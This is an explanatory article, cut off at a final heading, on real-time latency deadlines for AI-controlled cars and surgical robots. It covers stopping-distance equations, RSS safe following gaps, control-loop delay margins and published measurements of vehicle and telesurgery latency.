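# Real-time deadlines in driving and surgery, and what they demand of AI hardware

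## What a deadline is in a physical task

A real-time deadline is the moment after which a computer's answer is useless or harmful, however good it is. These deadlines exist wherever a computer controls something that moves, such as an automated car, a surgical robot or an aircraft on autopilot. They now matter for AI hardware because the most capable AI models are large and take time to run, while the road or the patient keeps changing. Anyone who wants to put such a model in control of brakes or a scalpel needs to know how short the time limits are, what evidence supports them, and whether present hardware can meet them.

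A car's surroundings change while its computer calculates. At 50 km/h the car covers almost 14 metres a second, so an answer that takes half a second to work out is based on where the car was about seven metres back. In chess, the pieces stay where they are while a program calculates, so a move that was right when the calculation began is still right when it ends. Even in speed chess, as Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding the Time to Think*, thinking only uses up the player's own time and doesn't change the board.

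Much AI training is turn-based, like chess. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, as pausing the environment while the program picks an action. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), Wen, Ye and colleagues removed the pause. They ran language models in three simple video games that moved on at a fixed rate and applied a default action whenever the model had no answer ready. In Snake, and in a game about crossing a busy road, the default was to keep going in the same direction. As the researchers cut the time per step to an eighth, the average score of a model that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. In one case, the snake kept moving while the model planned, so the plan was out of date and the snake hit a wall.

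Schneider, Schneider and colleagues found much the same in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), with a model they had trained on paused versions of Snake and Frogger. It lost at least 97% of its reward at the fastest pace they tried. Both groups measured time in tokens (the chunks of text a language model produces), so none of these numbers converts directly into milliseconds on a road. A model driving a car can still fail in the same way, by reasoning soundly about a situation that no longer exists.

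### From sensor to movement

An automated vehicle or robot repeats a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, software interprets the measurements (perception), a planner chooses what to do, and motors or brakes carry it out, which changes what the sensors measure next. Latency is the time between an event and the system's response to it. End-to-end latency covers the whole chain, from the sensor's measurement to the movement of the brakes, steering or instrument. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025), which deals with high-speed driving, counts the time data spends travelling between programs as part of this latency. A task's latency budget is the most end-to-end latency it can tolerate, and engineers often divide that budget among the stages.

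*Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the response time of a commercial shuttle with a top speed of 20 mph (32 km/h). Computing took 164 milliseconds (ms) on average, from sensor input to finished command. The command then took about 1 ms to cross the vehicle's internal data network, and the mechanical parts took about 19 ms to start reacting. Sensing took almost half of the computing time, mostly because of the processing that turns a raw camera signal into a usable image. Perception came next, and its slowest part was the neural network that detects objects. Planning took about 1% of the computing time.

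A full-size vehicle can be much slower. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed one that ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. It averaged 522 ms from perception to decision, not counting the time the sensors take to capture data or the brakes take to respond. At 40 mph, the car travels more than nine metres in 522 ms. Perception took 281 ms, planning 119 ms, preparing the sensor data 91 ms and working out the car's position 31 ms. These figures include the time spent passing data between programs (packing it into messages, copying them and unpacking them), which totalled 369 ms. He and Shi estimate that a more efficient way of sharing memory would reduce the average to 290 ms on the same processors.

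Two other vehicles show the same imbalance, and a chip ten times as fast would hardly change either one's reaction time. In the miniature car of *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), the neural network takes 2.5 ms of the median 59.5 ms from camera to actuation, while getting the image from the camera to the computer takes 27 ms. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports about 500 ms end to end for a car with a remote human driver. The camera accounts for some 120 ms of this, and the vehicle's steering response for about 270 ms, a figure estimated by subtraction.

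In most robotic surgery, a surgeon does the interpreting and planning, and the robot copies the surgeon's hands. The delay that matters is teleoperation latency, which *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures* defines as the time from the surgeon's movement of the controls until the surgeon sees the instrument move on the monitor. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the built-in delay of one surgical robot at about 150 ms, before any network delay. Distance can add less than that. In *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, a clinical trial with surgeon and patient in cities 450 to 2,200 km apart, the network round trip averaged 38 ms, while encoding and decoding the video took 20 ms and displaying it took 21 ms.

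In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) used a trained AI model to control a robot arm in appendectomies on live rabbits. A surgeon supervised and told the model which phase of the operation it was in, and the model completed three out of four appendectomies. The endoscope image was 55 ms old when it reached the computer. The robot arm began to follow a command after 85 ms, then approached its target with a time constant of 205 ms (the time it takes to cover about 63% of the distance). The model's own computing time adds to these delays. The researchers compensate for part of the total by skipping the first step or two of each movement the model plans, since those steps are out of date before the arm can carry them out.

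A chain of programs can finish late even when each program runs on schedule. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe an Autoware configuration in which one timer starts the object-tracking chain every 100 ms and another starts the control software every 30 ms. A measurement that arrives just after the 100 ms timer fires can wait almost 100 ms before processing begins, and the result can wait up to 30 ms more at the control stage. Together, these waits can delay the car's response by more than a tenth of a second. Yano and Azumi therefore treat correct timing as a property of the whole path from sensor to actuator.

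### Hard deadlines, soft deadlines and slow answers

Computer scientists call a system hard real-time if missing a deadline counts as a failure, however good the late answer is. In a soft real-time system, a late answer is a nuisance. *Fault Tolerant Real Time Systems* (2010) gives autopilots and monitors for critically ill patients as hard examples, and airline reservations as a soft one. In the same car, braking for a pedestrian has a hard deadline and recalculating a route has a soft one.

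No one can guarantee absolutely that a system will meet a hard deadline. Paul McKenney's textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) points out that whatever response time a computer guarantees, somebody can smash the computer with a hammer. One definition calls software hard real-time if it always meets its deadlines while the hardware works, but McKenney notes that this would be little comfort to a patient whose life-support machine has just failed. Another lets the system raise an alarm when it is about to be late, so that hospital staff can step in, but a machine that did nothing except raise the alarm would meet that definition. A usable requirement also has to state how often the system must be on time, or how many misses in a row are tolerable, and it has to cover the hardware as well as the program.

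The situation sets the deadline. Yu and colleagues' shuttle typically travels at 5.6 metres a second and needs about 4 metres to brake. If its sensors detect an obstacle 5 metres ahead, the shuttle has about one metre left before it must start braking, which it covers in less than 0.2 seconds. If they detect the obstacle at 8.3 metres, it has over 0.7 seconds. An obstacle 3 metres ahead is already within the braking distance, so no computer is fast enough to stop the shuttle in time.

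This makes averages a poor guide. The shuttle's computing took 149 ms at best and 164 ms on average, but 740 ms in the worst case. Such variation from one response to the next is called jitter, and tail latency is the latency of the slowest small share of responses. The network in the Chinese telesurgery trial had very little jitter, 0.39 ms on average. On He and Shi's vehicle, the average response took 522 ms, but one in a hundred took 1,037 ms or longer, and the slowest took 1,418 ms. In a system that makes ten decisions a second, a one-in-100 delay happens about every ten seconds, and a one-in-10,000 delay about every 17 minutes.

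Slow responses are probably not random. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the variation in their shuttle's positioning software's processing time to scene complexity. A view that changes a lot between images, such as a busy junction, gives the software more to process. If that holds for other systems, the computer is slowest where the deadline is likely to be short.

### Why 30 answers a second can all be late

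Speed figures for AI chips often measure throughput, the number of frames, tokens or actions per second. Latency is the age of each answer when it arrives, and a system can do very well on one and badly on the other.

If a car's camera delivers 30 images a second to a chain of six programs, and each program spends 33 ms on an image before passing it on, the full chain produces an answer every 33 ms. Each answer describes the street as it was 200 ms earlier, because the image has gone through all six programs. A child who runs out just after the camera takes a picture appears in the next one, 33 ms later, and affects the steering 200 ms after that, for a total delay of 233 ms. Doubling the camera's rate and running two copies of every program doubles the output to 60 answers a second, but shortens the delay only to 217 ms. At 50 km/h, the car travels more than three metres in 233 ms, and the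 shorter delay reduces that distance by 23 centimetres.

Yu and colleagues used this kind of pipeline to get ten commands a second from a computer that needed 164 ms for each, and they note that throughput was the easier requirement to meet. The robot arm in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also runs at ten commands a second, but each command is based on camera data only about 40 ms old: 30 ms for the data to arrive, 5 ms for processing and 5 ms for the neural network. The researchers then increased the network's time to 60 ms. The arm could keep the same rate, because 60 ms still fits into the 100 ms between commands, but its movements became shaky and its performance dropped substantially.

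Queues can cause worse problems. On He and Shi's vehicle, the positioning software produced 7.5 results a second from a laser scanner that supplied about ten scans a second. If such a program processed every scan in order, it would keep falling further behind. After ten seconds of driving, it would still produce 7.5 results a second, but it would be processing a scan 2.5 seconds old. He and Shi avoid this by overwriting old data with new, which loses some scans but is less harmful for a moving car than using old ones.

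### Pausing is also an action

In a physical task, something has to happen to the car or the instrument at the deadline, even if the computer has not finished. In Muppidi and colleagues' definition of a real-time task, at every step the environment applies the action the program has submitted, or a fallback if it has submitted none. In a car, the fallback may well be the previous command. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, imitate slow computers in a driving simulator by holding the last steering and pedal command until the next one is due, so a car leaving a bend keeps turning for a moment. How much harm this does depends on whether the task allows a pause.

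Some physical tasks can be paused at any moment. *MedVLA* (2026) describes a medical robot that performs a needle implantation under the direction of an AI model with 3 billion parameters. About every ten seconds, the model makes one decision, the robot moves the needle one small step, and the model gets a new image. The tissue stays still, so the needle can rest for as long as the model takes. Allowing more decisions also improved the results. The method succeeded 73% of the time with at most three decisions per attempt, and 95% of the time with at most six. If the tissue moved with the patient's breathing, it would move through two or three breaths in those ten seconds.

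To stop, a car at speed has to carry out a manoeuvre that requires working brakes, working steering and some idea of where the road is. Even the shuttle, at its low typical speed, needs 1.4 seconds of braking. Engineers call the final, stable stopped state a "minimal risk condition". Yano and Azumi argue that computing times in automated driving vary too much to rule out an occasional missed deadline, so an emergency stop must always be ready and take priority over everything else. For that purpose, Autoware keeps duplicates of some of its positioning, planning and control software, partly on a separate computer. These can stop the car using dead reckoning, which means estimating its position from its own motion. The emergency stop has its own deadlines, which the hardware has to meet while the main system is failing.

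Some tasks get worse while the machine is stopped. If a surgical robot freezes in front of a cut artery, the robot is in a safe state but the patient keeps losing blood. The time limit may be far longer than a car's, but stopping does not extend it. A car that has stopped on a level crossing has the same problem. A task can also change from one kind to another. An operation that could tolerate ten-second pauses no longer can once the needle nicks a vessel.

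## What the physics of braking and feedback control allows

While a car's computer works out what to do, the car travels its speed times the latency, vL. Once the brakes take hold with a constant deceleration a, the car needs v/a seconds to stop and averages half its original speed on the way, so it travels a further v²/(2a). Adding the two, as Weng and Yun do, gives the stopping distance:

d = vL + v²/(2a)

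If an obstacle comes into view at distance d, rearranging the equation gives the longest latency with which the car can still stop in time:

L = (d − v²/(2a)) / v

Here L is the end-to-end latency.

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a good surface, needs 13.8 metres to stop once the brakes take hold. If an obstacle is 15 metres ahead, the brakes must take hold within 1.2 metres, which the car covers in about 0.09 seconds. If the obstacle is 60 metres ahead, they must take hold within 46 metres, or about 3.3 seconds.

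With a latency of 0.5 seconds, the same car travels 6.9 metres towards the nearer obstacle before it starts to brake, and hits it at about 32 km/h. Half a second is not unusually slow, since the full-size car that ran Autoware averaged slightly more.

An answer that comes after this limit still has some value, because braking late is better than not braking. But the impact speed rises fastest just past the limit. The car hits the nearer obstacle at 5 or 6 km/h with 0.1 seconds of latency, 17 km/h with 0.2 seconds, and 23 km/h with 0.3 seconds.

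The equation also leaves out the time brakes take to build up force. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the values in a driver model from UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated cars. In that model, deceleration can grow by at most 12.65 m/s² each second. At that rate, the car in the example would take 0.55 seconds to reach its full 7 m/s². This would lengthen the stop as much as 0.27 seconds of extra latency, which is three times the whole allowance for the nearer obstacle. The model also caps the car's braking at 6 m/s². The car would then need 16.1 metres to stop, so it would hit an obstacle 15 metres ahead even with no latency.

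### Why there is no single latency budget

The same equation, still with braking of 7 m/s², gives very different allowances at other speeds and distances:

| Speed | Obstacle at 15 m | Obstacle at 30 m | Obstacle at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.2 s | 3.0 s | 6.6 s |
| 50 km/h | 0.09 s | 1.2 s | 3.3 s |
| 70 km/h | cannot stop | 0.15 s | 1.7 s |
| 100 km/h | cannot stop | cannot stop | 0.18 s |

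No single latency budget covers all driving. Going from 50 to 100 km/h quadruples the braking distance and cuts the allowance for the 60-metre obstacle from 3.3 seconds to 0.18. The budget also depends on how far away an obstacle is when it first becomes visible. A car whose sensors reach 200 metres has only 15 metres in which to stop if a child steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. *COLA* (2023), a study of tail latency in automated vehicles, examined four driving scenarios and found that road conditions and the behaviour of other vehicles also change the budget.

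*Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of calculation into a program that can run while the car drives. For each nearby vehicle, the program starts from a latency of, say, one second and lowers it in steps of 33 ms until the car could brake in time. Each camera's limit is the shortest latency found for any vehicle in its view. In one simulated scenario, the car followed another at 40 mph (64 km/h) until the leader swerved away and revealed a stationary obstacle. The front camera's limit fell to 167 ms at some moments, while the side cameras' limits stayed at or above 500 ms.

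Hsiao and colleagues include a delay that the simple equation leaves out. Perception software usually waits for several images to confirm that an object is real, and they assume it waits for five. Each extra millisecond of image processing therefore adds six milliseconds to the reaction time, one for the processing itself and five for the confirmation. They also convert latency into a frame rate by taking its reciprocal (167 ms becomes six images a second), which doesn't work for a pipeline that processes several images at once.

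When Hsiao and colleagues varied the speeds of the two vehicles, few combinations called for 15 or more images a second, and slightly harder combinations were impossible at any frame rate. The worked example shows why. At 50 km/h, a car with 0.5 seconds of latency can stop for anything it first sees at 20.7 metres or more, and a car with 0.1 seconds can stop from 15.2 metres. The faster computer prevents a collision only if the obstacle first appears between those distances, a band of five and a half metres. If the obstacle appears any closer, both cars hit it, though the one with less latency hits it more slowly. This narrow band is where faster hardware saves lives, and it widens in proportion to speed.

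A car with a slow computer can still stop in time if it drives slowly enough. *DrivingBench* (2026) put general-purpose vision-language models (AI models that take in images as well as text) in control of a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while they reasoned. The models' median times to issue a movement command ranged from 4.9 to 22.2 seconds. With the fastest model, the car typically travelled about four metres between the last image the model saw and the moment the command took effect. According to the stopping equation, a car with 4.9 seconds of latency can stop within 15 metres if it drives at 10.5 km/h or less. With 22.2 seconds, the limit is 2.4 km/h, about half walking pace.

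### The safe gap behind another car

The obstacle ahead is usually another car, which cannot stop instantly either. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for this and other situations. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

The rule for following assumes bad luck. The leader, travelling at speed u, suddenly brakes as hard as B. The follower, travelling at speed v, has not noticed yet and accelerates at A for the whole of its response time ρ. Only then does it brake, at b or harder. The safe gap is the distance the follower covers minus the distance the leader covers:

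d = vρ + Aρ²/2 + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Response time increases the gap in three ways: the follower travels during it, gains extra distance by accelerating, and then has to brake from a higher speed. Suppose both cars drive at 50 km/h and brake at 7 m/s², and the follower might accelerate at 3 m/s² during the response time. A response time of 0.1 seconds then requires a gap of 2 metres, 0.5 seconds requires 10.5 metres, and 1 second requires 22 metres. If the follower can only count on 6 m/s² of braking, the gap for 0.5 seconds grows to 13.3 metres.

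Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower who keeps this gap, and brakes as required whenever it becomes too small, never hits the leader. The proof assumes that the leader brakes no harder than B, but the follower cannot know how hard the leader can brake. Setting B very high would make the assumption safer, but with an infinite B the follower would have to treat every car ahead as if it were stationary, and traffic would stop flowing. They therefore want regulators to choose the values for other drivers' worst assumed behavior, which must be set before the rule can convert a latency into a following distance.

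Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, put measured response times into the formula. They made a dummy object appear in front of a simulated car and timed the reaction over 500 runs. In 99% of runs, the car reacted within 0.319 seconds when it planned its own path, and within 0.450 seconds when a server at the edge of the mobile network did the planning. With the values used above, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs a gap of 6.5 metres with the onboard planner and 9.4 metres with the server. Their software lets the server plan only while the gap is safe for the longer delay. As the gap shrinks, the software readies the onboard planner, and it switches over before the gap becomes too small for that planner too.

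Dehler and colleagues argue that the 99% figure is good enough because a system that runs ten times a second gets another chance 0.1 seconds later and will very probably be on time. This holds if slow responses are isolated, but if a crowded junction slows the computer for several cycles in a row, as the shuttle's timings suggest it can, the next response may be late too.

Friction affects the safe following distance more than response time does. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) calculates the gap required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a fixed response time of 0.5 seconds. Depending on how well each car could brake, the gap ranged from 1.4 metres to 727 metres. Behind a leader that can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²), a follower that can count on 0.6 g needs 40 metres, and one that can count on only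 0.3 g needs 100. The follower travels 12.5 metres in the half-second response time, so an error in estimating the road's grip can easily outweigh any gain from a faster computer.

The follower's grip is also hard to know in advance. Koopman and colleagues point to worn tyres, hot or wet brakes, slopes, and bends, where turning uses some of the tyres' grip. Two cars on the same snowy road can have different grip if one drifts slightly out of the cleared tracks. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving the safe gap for each one. It then remains uncertain whether the car has picked the right category. *VLM-CASE* (2026) instead adjusts the gap continuously. It bases the assumed braking on the reported road surface and adds a margin for poor visibility that grows with speed.

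Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the original formula, which compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. If the follower has much better brakes, the formula can miss a collision that happens while both cars are still moving. Suppose both cars drive at 50 km/h, the leader brakes at 5 m/s², and the follower holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 9 m/s². The original formula requires no distance between the cars, but the follower needs 1.4 metres to avoid touching the leader while they brake. The corrected formula also checks the moment when the two speeds match.

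### When no answer is fast enough

Roboticists call a situation an inevitable collision state if every path the vehicle could physically take from it ends in a crash. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines this formally for fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. A state is inevitable if all feasible paths from it, however long, eventually pass through forbidden space.

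A car can sometimes steer around an obstacle that it is too close to stop for. The car in the worked example needs 13.8 metres to stop. If its tyres can push it sideways at 7 m/s², it can shift two metres to one side in about 0.76 seconds, while it travels 10.5 metres. It could therefore avoid an obstacle 12 metres away by swerving into an empty lane. The difference is much larger at 100 km/h, where stopping takes 55 metres and swerving takes 21. Real cars take longer to start moving sideways, so the swerve figures are best cases. Even so, a deadline calculated from braking alone can be too early, though the later deadline applies only if the software knows what is in the next lane.

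*Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) describes how to find the last moment in a recorded drive when a collision could have been avoided. At each instant, an optimisation program looks for any combination of braking and steering that would have kept the car from hitting the others, given the paths they took. The collision becomes unavoidable when the program can no longer find one. This works well in hindsight, but a car on the road has to predict where the others will go, so it can't calculate its own last moment with the same confidence.

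A car breaches the RSS gap while it still has room to respond, before it reaches the inevitable collision state. As *ScenePilot* (2026) explains, the RSS distance allows for a follower that keeps moving, and perhaps accelerating, during its reaction time and then brakes only moderately, so it can be longer than the distance a car needs to avoid a crash. In the example with 0.5 seconds of response time, a follower 8 metres behind the leader breaks the 10.5-metre rule, but it would still stop in time if it were not accelerating.

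Some dangers remain however well a car drives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a multi-lane motorway, which has nowhere to go if one of them veers into it. A car can avoid every such position only by staying off the road. Their rules therefore guarantee that the car will not cause a crash, but not that it will never be in one, and no reduction in latency can provide that stronger guarantee.

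### Why delay makes steering oscillate

Braking for an obstacle is a single decision, but keeping a car in its lane or an instrument on its target takes continuous corrections, and delay is harmful even when nothing unexpected happens. A shower with a long pipe shows the same effect. The water is cold, so you turn the tap, feel no change, and turn it further, until the water is scalding. You overshoot because the water you feel left the tap before your last adjustment.

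Control engineers measure the effect of a delay in feedback control as phase lag, the fraction of a cycle by which the correction trails the error. For an error that swings back and forth f times a second, a delay of τ seconds adds a lag of 360° × f × τ. A delay of 0.1 seconds therefore adds 36° of lag when a full cycle takes one second, and 180° when it takes 0.2 seconds. At 180°, the correction arrives half a cycle late, when the error has changed sign, so it pushes the car further off course.

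A late correction can only sustain an oscillation if it is also strong enough. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which an error comes back around the loop at its original size, and above it the corrections are usually too weak to keep a swing going. The phase margin is the extra lag the system can bear at that frequency before it becomes unstable. Dividing the margin by the frequency gives the longest delay the system can absorb:

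tolerable delay = phase margin / crossover frequency

The longest delay a feedback loop can tolerate, in seconds, is its phase margin in radians divided by its crossover frequency in radians per second. A loop with a margin of 60 degrees and a crossover of 1 Hz becomes unstable at a delay of 167 ms, a sixth of a one-second cycle. Mirkin's *Introduction to Control (00340040) lecture no. 10* gives 45 to 60 degrees as the usual rule of thumb for the margin, and at 45 degrees the limit falls to 125 ms. Performance deteriorates well before the delay reaches these limits. In the 60-degree loop, a delay of 100 ms uses up 36 degrees and leaves 24, well under the rule of thumb.

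Fast feedback systems tolerate less delay than slow ones. Mirkin compares two loops with the same phase margin, one with a crossover frequency a hundred times higher than the other. The slower loop can tolerate 23.6 seconds of delay, and the faster one 0.236 seconds. In a worked exercise in *Delay and delay margin*, making the corrections ten times stronger reduces the tolerable delay from 3.49 seconds to about 0.3. A designer with a slow computer can therefore usually keep a car stable by making it steer gently, but the car will take longer to return to its lane.

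*A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control* (Festl and Stolz, 2025) tests three common steering methods in a simulation where the vehicle moves at only 1 m/s, so its weight and momentum hardly matter. Without delay, all three methods bring the vehicle smoothly onto the intended path. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, in which the vehicle travels 40 centimetres, all three make it weave from side to side. Tuning a method to reach the path faster makes the weaving worse.

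A sliding car tolerates less delay than one that is braking normally. Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Drifting in the Future*, built software that holds a car in a controlled skid, as expert drivers do when the tyres have lost their grip. In their simulation, adding delay to the steering and engine commands caused oscillations, which became catastrophic above 95 ms. At 50 km/h a car travels 1.3 metres in that time, which would rarely determine whether it can stop for an obstacle.

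The formula assumes a single crossover frequency and a linear system, in which doubling the input doubles the response. Tyres at the edge of their grip do not respond linearly. Mirkin also warns against taking the margins too seriously, since a loop can have excellent values for both standard margins and still be close to instability.

### Moving tissue and the sense of touch

Most of a car's stopping distance is braking distance, which a faster computer cannot shorten, but a surgical instrument's overshoot comes almost entirely from latency. An instrument that moves at 20 mm/s and can slow down at 2 m/s² stops within 0.1 mm once it starts braking. With 0.2 seconds of latency, it first travels another 4 mm.

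The target may also move. If an instrument aims at where the tissue was when the camera recorded it, the error is roughly the tissue's speed times the latency. Suppose breathing moves a patch of tissue smoothly back and forth over 10 mm. At 15 breaths a minute, its top speed is about 8 mm/s. A point on the heart moving the same distance at 70 beats a minute reaches about 37 mm/s. The rabbit-appendectomy robot took 140 ms from camera image to first movement, not counting the AI model's computing time. At these top speeds, that delay would cause an error of about 1 mm on the tissue moved by breathing and 5 mm on the heart. To keep the error within half a millimetre, the system would need a latency of no more than about 64 ms for the breathing and 14 ms for the heart. A real heart contracts more abruptly, so its peak speed would be higher and the latency limit shorter.

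Force feedback is far more demanding. Some surgical robots push back on the surgeon's hand to convey how hard the instrument presses on the tissue. The simplest version imitates a spring. When the instrument goes in by a distance x, the handle pushes back with a force Kx, where K is the stiffness. With a delay τ, the handle responds to where the instrument was a time τ earlier. If the hand moves inwards at speed v, that earlier position is x − vτ, and the force is Kx − Kτv. The delay therefore changes the force by Kτv, which grows with speed and always acts in the direction of motion, the opposite of friction. The handle resists too little on the way in and pushes too hard on the way out, so every tap on the tissue adds energy. Unless friction in the hand and the mechanism absorbs that energy, the handle starts to buzz or kick.

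Designers usually run force-feedback loops at about 1,000 cycles a second. At that rate, the handle holds each force for 1 ms, so the force is on average half a millisecond out of date. If the stiffness is 1 newton per millimetre and the hand moves at 100 mm/s, the average error is 0.05 newtons. At 30 updates a second, a typical video rate, the error is 1.7 newtons, about the weight of an apple. If the force signal had to cross a network with the 38 ms average round trip of the Chinese telesurgery trial, the error would be 3.8 newtons.

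The rate of 1,000 updates per second is a convention. The error is proportional to stiffness, so the loop could run a tenth as fast for tissue a tenth as stiff, but would need to run faster for contact with bone. A small local controller can run this loop because it only involves multiplication and addition. An AI model that needs 100 ms for each output could decide where the instrument should go, but it would be too slow to reproduce the feel of the tissue.

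### What prediction can offset

All these limits hold for a controller that treats its latest measurement as current. A controller can instead use the commands it has already sent to predict where the vehicle will be when the next command takes effect, and steer based on that prediction.

Festl and Stolz do this with a simple model of how a vehicle moves. In an ideal test with a full second of delay, the simulated car followed the same curve onto its path as a car with no delay, one second later. Werner and colleagues did it with a real sports car, a Mercedes-AMG whose steering lagged its commands by 140 ms and whose engine lagged by 280 ms. Both delays are well past the 95 ms at which control of the simulated skid failed. Their predictor calculates the car's motion 170 ms ahead in steps of 10 ms. With it, the car drifted in circles and figures of eight and stayed within 1.1 metres of its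 intended path. The 95 ms limit came from the controller's lack of prediction rather than from the car.

The accuracy of a prediction depends on the model used to make it. Werner and colleagues had to replace their first models of the steering and the engine because neither matched the measurements, and they settled on 170 ms by trial. Festl and Stolz note that errors accumulate the further ahead a controller predicts. A patch of ice changes how the car responds, which makes the prediction wrong when accuracy matters most. In surgery, software could anticipate much of the motion caused by breathing and heartbeat, because they repeat, but it could not anticipate a cough.

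No model of the car's own motion can reveal a child behind a parked van, so the only thing the car can do in advance is slow down. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compared models of how drivers respond to danger on motorways, and found that gentle early braking is very important for reducing the number of unpreventable crashes. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a ball that rolls into the street, which should make the car expect a child to follow. If the car in the worked example slows from 50 to 40 km/h when it sees the ball, and the child appears 15 metres ahead, the longest permissible latency rises from 0.09 to 0.56 seconds.

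## How engineers and regulators set time limits for driving

The time allowed by the stopping equation depends on speed and distance, but an engineer choosing a car's computer needs a single figure to design for. The most common figure is 100 milliseconds. *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) made the best-known case for it.

### Where 100 milliseconds came from

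Lin and colleagues at the University of Michigan needed a requirement for testing which kinds of chip could run a self-driving system. Regulators had not yet written one, so the researchers started from human reaction times. Earlier research had found that drivers react in about 600 ms when they expect an interruption and in 850 ms when they don't. To avoid an accident, a typical driver takes 0.96 seconds to release the accelerator, 1.64 seconds to begin steering and 2.2 seconds to reach maximum braking. The fastest action a human driver can perform takes 100 to 150 ms. The researchers argued that an automated car should react faster than a person, so it should process the traffic situation within 100 ms. They said this matched figures from Mobileye and from Udacity, an online school that had built a self-driving car.

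The last step of the argument is the weak one. A computer that took 500 ms would react faster than every driver in that list except the one performing the fastest possible action, and nobody judges a traffic situation in 100 ms. The argument also leaves out speed, braking and distance. A faster computer will sometimes prevent a collision, but that doesn't show that the limit should be 100 ms.

Lin and colleagues also set a minimum frame rate. The system should update its picture of the traffic at least once every 100 ms. The wait for the next image adds to the processing time, so a system can meet both limits and still take 200 ms to decide before the brakes begin to move.

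Lin and colleagues' choice of percentile has held up better than their time limit. Operators of large computer systems often judge them by the 95th or 99th percentile, the time within which 95% or 99% of responses arrive. Lin and colleagues called for the 99.99th percentile or even the worst case, because the software that locates the car varied greatly in speed and a late response on the road can kill someone.

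Researchers built a driving system from the best software published at the time. Three tasks (detecting objects, tracking them and locating the car) took more than 94% of the computation, and ordinary processors could not finish them in time. Graphics processors cut the tail latency by a factor of 169, chips designed only for these tasks by a factor of 93, and reprogrammable chips by a factor of 10. The whole system met the 100 ms target with such accelerators. The graphics processors also gave off a lot of heat, and removing the computer's heat from the cabin almost doubled the system's power use. These results apply to the neural networks of 2018.

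### How fast a human driver is

Reaction time is hard to use as a standard even for people, because it varies with the person and the task. Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues (2026), in *(hu)Man vs. Machine*, compared human drivers with the software that a student team at Oxford Brookes University ran on a driverless race car. The software's end-to-end latency was 277 ms, compared with 600 to 700 ms for typical drivers on the road. Elite racing drivers took about 330 ms just to press a button when they saw a signal, and other people took 370 ms.

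Driverless student cars are still slower round a track than human-driven ones. In the timed figure of eight at the Formula Student Germany competition, the three best driverless cars of 2019 took 70% longer than the three best human-driven cars. By 2025 the difference had shrunk to 6.6%.

Amaritei and colleagues point out that an experienced driver already has a good idea of what could happen next and only has to correct it. By contrast, someone who takes control of a car with no prior information can need six to eight seconds. "Faster than a human" can therefore mean anything from a tenth of a second to several seconds, depending on what the human knew beforehand.

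### Working back from the obstacle

Yu and colleagues instead calculated the time limit for their shuttle from the stopping equation. They subtracted 20 ms for the vehicle's network and mechanical parts from the latency the equation allowed, and the computer could use the rest.

The computer accounted for 88% of the delay between detecting an event and starting to react, so it offered the most room to save time. But sensing made up almost half of the computer's share, so the shuttle would still have needed about 100 ms to respond even if perception and planning had taken no time.

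The biggest saving the engineers report came from moving positioning to a separate reprogrammable chip, because it had been competing with object recognition for the same graphics processor. The move cut the time for recognising the scene from 120 to 77 ms and end-to-end latency by about 23%. Adding a second server instead would have drawn 31 watts even when idle, reducing driving time per charge by 0.3 hours and, at one tourist site in Japan, daily revenue by about 3%.

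In an emergency, the shuttle's radar and sonar can also trigger the brakes directly, bypassing the main computer, in as little as 30 ms. The shuttle can then stop for an obstacle 4.1 metres away, whereas the main computer needs 5 metres on average. The vehicle therefore has two time limits, and if the main computer misses its own, the usual result is an abrupt stop, provided the radar or sonar has detected the obstacle. The main computer controlled the vehicles over 90% of the time.

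The shuttle's best computing time, 149 ms, exceeded the 100 ms target. By 2020 the vehicles had nevertheless covered more than 200,000 miles in commercial service, because they never went faster than 20 mph and could fall back on the shortcut.

### A 350-millisecond budget in a 2026 car

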